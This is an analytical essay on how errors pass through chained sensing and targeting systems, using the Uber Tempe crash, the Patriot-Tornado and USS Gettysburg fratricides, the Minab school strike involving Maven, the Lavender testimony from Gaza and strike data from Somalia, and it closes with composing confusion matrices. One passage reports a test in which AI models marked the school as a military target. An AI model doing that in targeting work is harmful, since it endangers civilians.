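On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the SUV's data.

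The SUV carried radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted where the object would go. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes the prediction rules. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would keep moving along that lane. It made no assumption about where an "other" object was going, so it treated the object as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions, but when the label changed, it ignored those positions and started again.

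| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the SUV's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
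| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The radar detected the woman when the SUV was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until the impact. She was crossing the road throughout, but until 1.5 seconds before impact the software predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along the next lane. Each time the software changed her label, it lost the earlier positions that showed her crossing.

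Two of those positions would have been enough for a rough forecast of her path. Going by the lane widths in the NTSB's report, she walked about 10 feet between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before the impact. At that pace she would enter the SUV's lane about 1.5 seconds before the impact, which is when the log first shows her partly in the SUV's path.

A correct label might not have helped immediately, because by default the software didn't predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross. It could predict a crossing only from her measured speed, and only while it kept labelling her as a pedestrian.

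The detector would have passed a test on its own, and the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The path predictor would probably have passed too, if its testers had used objects with stable labels. The classifier was wrong every time, but a few seconds of changing labels would hardly affect its average accuracy over a long drive. The wrong labels did so much damage because of the rules for passing information from the classifier to the path predictor. Under those rules, when an object's label changed, the path predictor lost information about where the object had been.

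After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. Uber also ran a simulation in which a later version of the software recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. The simulation can't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed, because the new version also labeled her correctly and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

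A targeting platform could have the same fault. If it opened a new entry whenever a vehicle's label changed, a truck that analysts had already dismissed could return to the list as a new launcher. Uber's engineers had a written rule they could find and change, but there was no such rule to correct in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, where the pedestrian detectors got worse when a new depth model changed their training data.

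### One second without braking

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV could no longer steer around the woman. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. Avoiding her now required more than these limits allowed. In such an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but received no alert that the delay had begun.

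Uber told the NTSB that it added the pause because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the software braked up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

By a rough calculation, the SUV could have stopped within its braking limits if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact, when it was about 42 metres away. At that moment the software had labelled the woman as a bicycle moving along the next lane. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but found that the braking design as a whole had increased the risk. A one-second pause is much safer when the earlier stages recognize a hazard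 four seconds before impact rather than 1.2 seconds.

The last check was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB named the probable cause of the crash as her failure to watch the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

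About 23 minutes before the crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident. Investigators know this only because the crash followed.

The software and the operator were poor backups for each other. The braking design relied on an alert person, but people become less alert when they supervise automation that rarely fails, according to research the NTSB cites. Each test car had carried two people until about five months before the crash, when Uber gave both jobs to one operator.

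Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but tests by an independent British laboratory also supported the finding. Volvo's system would probably have helped, but engineers found a way to run it alongside Uber's only after the crash.

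### The Tornado that matched a missile

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot is a system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. According to the ministry's *Military aircraft accident summary* page, staff write these summaries in non-technical language for non-specialists, so this one has no log like the one from Tempe.

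The error began with classification. Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, were very broad and covered many types from around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent towards its base. The crew's display then showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

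The next safeguard was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground unit sends a signal and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and that the cockpit had shown no warning. A reply in the encrypted mode, Mode 4, would have prevented both the classification and the attack.

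Patriot's software used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for classifying a target as a missile. Anyone who saw the missile symbol and then took the lack of a reply as separate confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice, much like the software that received two copies of one drone report. The summary doesn't show whether the crew reasoned this way.

The battery could have checked another mode, the unencrypted Mode 1 that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board considered this a contributory factor. The fault in the Tornado and the missing codes arose separately, but the two modes may not have been independent checks, because if the power failure disabled every mode, the Tornado wouldn't have replied in Mode 1 either.

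The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery. As a result, they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have identified the Tornado as friendly. The board thought the poor connection might also explain why they had trouble getting the Mode 1 codes, which another check relied on.

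The lack of a cockpit warning had a similar effect, because the crew could use the procedures for a failed IFF only if they knew it had failed. Ground staff had successfully tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF mode before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that it had replied to any signal during the flight. The officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off.

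The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they followed their rules of engagement. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to recognize false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

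Many parts of this chain would have passed their own tests. The battery's Mode 4 unit worked, the Tornado had passed its ground check, and the software applied the criteria people had set. Patriot also did well against its intended targets, ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success.

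The board reviewed three friendly-fire incidents from the war. In two of them, Patriot units fired on coalition aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 flights, and the board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy ballistic missiles at 4,000 to one. Two aircraft in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, far below the false alarm rate of one in 200 in the earlier example of a detector and a classifier. But if the units fired only at the nine missiles and these two aircraft, nearly one in five of their targets was friendly. The Tornado was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, and the board's public summary gives no count of missiles of that type.

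According to the summary, Patriot, warships and radar aircraft also lacked the links to routinely share and match their tracks, though people tended to assume that they did so. Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found enough support to fix it.

A missing reply is much weaker evidence that a track is hostile when IFF equipment is unreliable. Suppose a track has a 10 percent chance of being a missile. If friendly aircraft fail to reply only 1 percent of the time and missiles never reply, silence raises the chance to 92 percent. But if the IFF equipment is out of order on one friendly aircraft in five, silence raises it only to about 35 percent. These rates are invented to illustrate why a crew needs to know how often the equipment fails. A search of the no-strike list can mislead in the same way, because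 finding no match may mean that the site is unprotected or that the list is incomplete.

### Unknown aircraft over the Red Sea

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected, and rescuers later recovered them. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quote extensively from the Navy's 152-page investigation.

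Yemen's Houthi forces had fired drones and cruise missiles at the carrier's group that night. The Gettysburg's crew misidentified the first jet as another Houthi cruise missile. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's system had tagged both jets as "unknown".

Several sources of information that could have corrected the mistake were unreliable. The ship's IFF system had intermittent faults, including out-of-date displays and replies that did not match other tracking data. According to TWZ, the people on watch did not know the system wasn't working. Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening and had been failing for weeks. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing the missiles. A radar aircraft overhead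 also had problems with its radar.

Some of these faults only coincided; the helicopter landing, for example, doesn't explain the trouble with the radar aircraft. But poor reporting made the faults in IFF and Link 16 more dangerous. Air Force Times quotes the investigation's finding that "expectation and false belief" led people to think both systems were working. If the ship's IFF could not receive replies at all, it would have shown no reply from either a friendly jet or a cruise missile, so the lack of a reply would have been no evidence of an attack.

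The IFF fault in the Tornado case was in the aircraft, while the reported faults on the Gettysburg were in the ship's own system. A Navy officer told reporters that a related software problem affected other ships, so a second ship asked to confirm an identification might have repeated the error.

The Gettysburg's crew also had access to more information than the isolated Patriot battery. The Navy's investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given everything available to the ship's captain. They found that he had lost awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The British board, by contrast, found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules.

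The parts of the Gettysburg's chain that would have passed a test alone are harder to identify. The ship's sensors did detect the jets, and a brief test of an IFF system with intermittent faults could have found nothing wrong. The clearest interface failure was that known equipment faults were not reported to the watch that relied on the equipment. A targeting pipeline would need to pass on information about such faults along with its labels. For example, if a database has been offline since six o'clock, an analyst who sees "no match" should also see that.

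Evidence of the mistake appeared almost at once. A military lawyer with the carrier group saw friendly tracks where the supposed cruise missile had been, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet, because the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. A third jet was also targeted, but the crew did not fire at it.

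The official explanation puts more weight on people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, and doesn't mention the equipment faults. The Navy has blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions, so it's hard to judge how much weight the investigators gave each cause. But a senior officer said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on fixing deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' combat system.

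Limited training together may explain why the group had not found more of these problems earlier. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. An official from the group told investigators that they would have liked more than two days of practice together at sea. He said that when something didn't work, they had no time to try another way and went on to the next item on the list.

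## What is known from wartime strikes

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The error began with a database entry, years before any software recommended the site as a target. The case therefore provides evidence about the lookup, ranking and human reviews in a targeting pipeline, but little about detectors or classifiers.

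### A record that nobody corrected

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US intelligence still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that the school had walls and separate entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, also a Bloomberg story, reports that this tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Commanders never received the remark. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, but nobody updated the entry. The correction was lost between stages of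 the pipeline, much as a detected launcher can be.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in changes. In 2017 staff began updating several thousand outdated target records for North Korea, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. The database's planned replacement is years behind schedule.

In late February 2026, planners at Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, looked for strikes that would paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond. The naval branch of the Revolutionary Guard was a high priority. The Minab site went into Maven Smart System with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. US forces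 hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. If so, the images dated from about 2019, after the walls and the playground had appeared, so the age of the imagery alone may not explain the mistake. To catch the mistake, someone would also have had to check whether the images still matched the record.

### How a wrong record passes the later checks

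Each later stage in a pipeline assesses some aspect of the site, and most start from what the database already contains. The table shows an outdated entry like Minab's passing through five typical steps. It is a reconstruction, since nobody has published what each reviewer at Centcom saw.

| Step | Question | Answer if the entry is taken as true |
|---|---|---|
| No-strike lookup | Is this a protected site? | No, it is a military facility |
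| Ranking | Does striking it serve the first day's aims? | Yes, it belongs to the Guard's naval branch |
| Legal review | Is this type of facility a lawful target? | Yes |
| Weapon choice | What can destroy a building at these coordinates? | A cruise missile |
| First damage assessment | Did the missiles hit the intended target? | Yes |

Each stage's output is correct for the naval facility listed in the database. A tester who gave each stage accurate records would probably find no faults, and could still approve a pipeline that destroys a school when a record is wrong.

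The first row offers the least protection. Under US targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed, MIDB is the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists. The same outdated entry can put a site on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list, so comparing the two would not expose the mistake.

Four independent reviews that each catch half of all wrong nominations let about 6 percent of them through. But when all four reviews rely on the same wrong entry, they all let the nomination through.

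The last row affects how many such mistakes anyone discovers. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that staff completed the first two stages of damage assessment within a week of the attack. Those stages cover basic questions, such as whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. In the next stage, analysts normally examine all the available intelligence. Commanders had not ordered that stage by early July, although it almost always follows a noteworthy strike. The Minab error became public because the missiles killed more than a hundred children. If a missile accurately hits a warehouse that changed hands years ago, the first two stages may record a success, and the error may never be discovered.

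One check that uses other evidence is target vetting, which US doctrine treats as optional. It includes a review of new imagery and of any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", and Centcom did vet targets before the war. But vetting can expose an outdated entry only if the vetters look at newer evidence.

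The military also had teams to reduce civilian harm, and their work included mapping the civilians currently around a site. The Pentagon had cut several of these teams by roughly 90 percent, and Centcom's had gone from ten people to one. No team member reviewed the Minab site, which the officials blamed on the cuts and on a decision to leave the teams out of planning. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken Centcom's one remaining specialist about 167 hours. Even a full team might have missed the school, and the officials did not claim that it would have caught the error.

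### Who was supposed to check the data

Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old information and inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target, according to the officials. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

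Both sides may be correctly describing the same gap, since software can work as designed and still lack a check that its users believe it performs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warned of this risk. The Gettysburg's crew had a similar problem when they assumed their identification system and data link were working.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This suggests that the staff's expectation was wrong at the time. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no numbers. How much they help depends on which sources they compare. Software that checks an outdated entry against other copies of that entry will find them consistent, but a comparison with recent imagery or a public map could reveal a school.

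A warning prevents a mistaken strike only if someone acts on it. CNN had reported earlier that senior commanders ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on possible targets in Iran because of "expediency". If that is right, better flags in Maven might not have prevented the strike on the school, because some commanders already knew that records were old and went ahead.

A contract can assign responsibility for data between a company and a government, but the attacker still has the duty to verify a target. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. They said the failure "went beyond negligence".

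### The case for blaming people

Within three weeks of the attack, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. The compound would have been a deliberate target, selected in advance from a list the US had compiled over decades, whereas military AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets.

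This account explains well where the error started. Later reporting supports it, since people noticed that the building was different but left the entry unchanged. The account explains less about why the error was not corrected before the missiles were launched. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg six months later listed overreliance on Maven among the causes, alongside the rush and the cuts in staff. A human mistake can pass through a pipeline because later staff trust the software too much, so blaming people for the entry does not rule out faults in the rest of the process.

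Albergotti also argued that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake. He wrote that an internet search or a closer look at satellite imagery could have revealed the school, and that a scan of Iranian business listings had found it. Computer vision can compare old and new images of a site, but he could not determine whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

A later test gives some reason for doubt. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes an experiment in which Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gave general-purpose models satellite photographs of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. The photographs showed a wall between the school and the compound. When told the images were real, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials, more often than any other model tested.

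The test did not include the comparison or the internet search that Albergotti had in mind. Vals counted a trial if the model's box covered the school, so a large box around the whole compound could count. The test does not indicate that any of these models contributed to the strike. It does show that a model with recent photographs can repeat the error in the old database, so replacing the human reviewer with such a model would not reliably have saved the school.

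### An investigation without a published report

Nearly everything known about the internal causes comes from unnamed officials. Reuters reported on 5 March that the US military's initial inquiry had found American forces likely responsible for the Iran school strike. The full investigation went to Centcom in April. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that Democratic senators had called for its findings within a week. In October, the Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that top officials intended to wait at least until after the elections. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would force disclosure. News coverage up to the beginning of December 2026 gives no sign that the Pentagon has released the report.

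Bloomberg, CNN, Reuters and The New York Times broadly agree that old intelligence played a part. But some of them may have spoken to the same few people, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. The satellite images are stronger evidence because anyone can buy and examine them. They show that the change was visible, but the accounts of Maven's role depend on what the officials said.

### Lavender and the systems linked to it

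The most detailed public testimony about a chain of targeting software comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published Yuval Abraham's interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said a second system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted staff when a man marked as a target entered his family home, and other software estimated how many civilians would be in the building.

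Lavender classifies people rather than vehicles. According to the officers, its inputs included frequent changes of phone and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army approved it for selecting targets about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 percent to be correct.

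If that rate held for the full list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. In a population of about 2.2 million, the false alarm rate would be roughly one in 600, far lower than in the earlier examples with launchers. It would still produce thousands of errors because so many people were scored.

The definition of a correct identification adds more uncertainty to that figure than sampling error does. With 300 names in the sample, a measured error rate of 10 percent would be consistent with about 2,400 to 5,000 mistakes on the full list. But one officer said the training data included civil defence workers because the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Checkers with an equally loose definition would have counted such people as correctly identified.

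According to the officers, the army also changed the score at which the system marked someone, which made the number of targets rise and fall. As a hypothetical example, suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 people, 90 percent of whom were correctly marked. If a lower threshold then added 17,000 people, of whom 70 percent were correctly marked, the full list would contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19 percent. The sample's 10 percent error rate could have been accurate for the original list, but it would not apply to the longer one. An error rate is therefore of little use without the threshold that produced it.

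The officers said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. This check can catch a woman marked by mistake, but not the errors the officers described among men, such as a man with the same name and nickname as a militant or one using a phone that a militant once owned.

A man whom Lavender had marked correctly could also be somewhere else by the time the bomb fell. "Where's Daddy?" signaled when he came home, but hours could pass before the attack, and some sources described strikes on houses that the target had already left. This error comes from the delay between two stages, so a test of Lavender's labels would not detect it.

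The estimate of bystanders had a separate weakness. The officers described a calculation that took the number of people who normally lived in a house and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly evacuated:

estimated occupants = usual occupants × (1 − share evacuated).

If half the neighbourhood had left, the software estimated that a house with ten residents held five people. But families tend to leave together, so this estimate can be right on average across a street and still be wrong for every house. If half the families on a street of ten-person households have left, each house holds either ten people or none.

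Linking this estimate to the tracking system could make it less accurate. A man is probably more likely to come home at night if his family is still there. If alerts came only from occupied houses, the software would estimate 500 people in 100 such houses when there were 1,000. The officers said commanders could accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. If the limit were 15 and the estimate were half the true figure, a strike on a building with 30 civilians would appear to be within the limit. The bystander model could look accurate in a survey of the whole neighbourhood and still undercount people in the houses that the tracking system selected.

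The Israeli military denied central parts of this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and officers assessed the expected civilian harm of each strike. The denial that it used AI this way is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find dangerous people from their resemblance to known ones. The accounts differ more sharply on what analysts did with the names, but written rules can require an independent examination even if staff under pressure spend 20 seconds on it.

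Later reporting supports the testimony on bystanders better than the error rate. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that the military had often relied on a simple statistical model, based largely on phone use across a neighbourhood, instead of watching each building. Human Rights Watch had raised similar concerns that September about the quality of the data behind four Israeli targeting tools. Neither organization published a test of Lavender on a sample with known answers.

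In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May of that year, when Gaza's health ministry counted about 53,000 deaths. The military disputed the figures. Even if they are accurate, they don't give Lavender's error rate, because they cover every kind of attack and because civilian deaths include families killed beside correctly identified militants.

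### A vehicle that human observers had missed

A better detector can also lead to a wrongful strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes a case from October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, and most surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven's vision software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

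The survivor, a farm labourer named Barakat, said the vehicle was carrying three friends home from work at an olive press. The attack killed the other two. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became known only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book.

If Barakat's account is right, the detector correctly found a vehicle, and the error was in the decision to treat it as a threat. The public account does not include what label, if any, the software gave the vehicle, or what else the commander knew. A test that scored the detector on finding vehicles would count this detection as a success. Without it, the commander might not have made the mistake, so a detector with higher recall can increase wrong attacks when the next stage identifies people poorly. In the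 earlier case of the shepherd, however, a faster detection might have stopped a strike.

Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, lists Palantir as the developer and Project Maven as the model. This is more specific than the evidence allows. Several defence contractors worked on Maven's vision algorithms, according to Shabibi, and nobody has identified whose algorithm found the vehicle.

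### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The same investigation compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when, according to Manson, the military introduced Maven there. The counts come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
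|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, but most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths, about a third of the increase, reflect more deaths per strike.

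The share of harmful strikes also rose only modestly given how few strikes there were, from about 9 of 64 (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

A change in US rules also makes the comparison harder. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened these rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and the risk in each one, even if software played no part.

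The rules were loosened about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes those months of loose rules. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in 2017 after the designation, more than in the previous five years combined. The surge therefore began without Maven. Only the "before" period includes time under the strict rules, which is enough to produce a difference between the two periods.

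The answer depends heavily on where the count starts, and another baseline gives the opposite result. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports older Airwars figures of at least 59 civilian deaths in 67 strikes and ground operations under Trump's two predecessors, and at least 134 in 276 during his first term. Minimum deaths per operation fell from 0.88 to 0.49. This comparison is no better as a test of Maven, because it includes ground raids and Trump's first 11 months in office.

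It is also not public which strikes used Maven. Suppose it helped with one in five of the later strikes. If it doubled the chance of civilian harm in those, from 14 to 28 percent, the rate across all the later strikes would rise only to about 17 percent. If it halved the chance, the overall rate would fall to about 13 percent. With 64 strikes in one period and 153 in the other, neither change would be distinguishable from chance variation.

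Shabibi finds no evidence that introducing AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to people who claim such benefits, but the counts could not have revealed a moderate benefit. Shabibi also acknowledges that other factors contributed to the increase. Citing Manson's book, Shabibi reports that the first Maven models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain, but doesn't apply the figure to Somalia. Developers had first trained the models on drone footage from that country.

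Even the number of civilians killed is uncertain. Experts told The Intercept in 2019 that relaxed targeting standards could be one reason US forces killed civilians and counted them as combatants. If the attacker's own classification of the dead is accepted as true, a wrong nomination can be counted as correct in the statistics.

### What each account reveals about a single model

None of these accounts has all the data that a tester would need to calculate both the precision and the recall of a model.

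| Account | What it traces | Error rate for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Officials on Minab | One wrong record through several stages | None |
| Officers on Lavender | Several linked systems and their human checks | About 10 percent of names, unverified |
| Reports on Barisha | One detection and the decision that followed | None |
| Counts in Somalia | Harm across a whole campaign | None |

The Minab account is the most useful of these for finding where checks depended on the same information. Only the Lavender testimony gives an error rate for a particular model, but the army has kept its sample and the standard it used secret. The Somalia study covers the most strikes but has the least information about what the software did in any of them.

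Wider use of Maven will make before-and-after comparisons harder. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that the system supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. That leaves hardly any strikes without Maven to compare them with. Dividing the one school by 13,500 does not give a meaningful error rate (it would be 0.007 percent), because nobody has published a check of what the other strikes hit.

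Outcome data on strikes in Somalia are also becoming scarcer. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that in 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments, though it still publishes the number of strikes.

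## Predicting the whole from tests of the parts

If no one has tested the complete pipeline, an analyst can try to calculate its reliability from tests of its stages. The product rule does this with one number per stage. A confusion matrix also records which mistakes a stage makes. The published methods come mainly from research on self-driving cars and taxiing aircraft. They cover perception and the control decision that follows it, but not a prioritizer or a human reviewer.

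### Multiplying two confusion matrices

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 percent of launchers and 90 percent of trucks. A prioritizer then marks each vehicle as urgent or routine. It marks 80 percent of the vehicles labelled "launcher" as urgent, and 5 percent of those labelled "truck".

A launcher can be marked urgent in two ways, with the right label or with the wrong one, and the probabilities add up to

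0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.725.

For a truck, the same sum is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 0.125. Multiplying the two matrices does this for every combination of true object and final output:

P(output | truth) = sum over all labels of P(label | truth) × P(output | label).

The matrix product is correct only if, once the label is known, the prioritizer's output does not depend on what was really there. This holds if the prioritizer receives only the label, but can fail if it also receives an image or a location. Suppose trucks mislabelled as launchers are mostly parked at depots, and the prioritizer therefore marks 95 percent of them urgent. The chance that a truck is marked urgent is then 14 percent. If the prioritizer instead checks the image again and marks only 30 percent of the mislabelled trucks urgent, the chance is 7.5 percent. The matrix product is 12.5 percent in both cases.

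The rows of the second matrix also have to correspond to the labels that stage receives from the first, but vendors usually test classifiers on objects whose true class is known. If two classifiers each label 90 percent of launchers and trucks correctly, multiplying their matrices gives an 18 percent chance that the second one calls a truck a launcher. If the second classifier ignores the first one's label and looks only at the image, the actual chance is 10 percent. Even a correctly measured second matrix may become invalid after the first model is upgraded, because of the entanglement described earlier.

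### A car that classifies the same pedestrian ten times

Many systems classify an object repeatedly as they approach or track it. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) turns a confusion matrix into a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

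In Badithela and colleagues' example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells towards a stretch of sidewalk beside cell 57. The sidewalk has a pedestrian, some other object or nothing on it. If there is a pedestrian, the car must stop at cell 56. Otherwise it must not stop there. In either case, it must never stop earlier. They write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually be true.

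At each step the perception model labels the sidewalk, and the controller treats the label as correct. The car can change its speed by only one cell per step. It slows to a crawl when the label is "object" and speeds up when the label is "empty".

| What is there | Labelled pedestrian | Labelled object | Labelled empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
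| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

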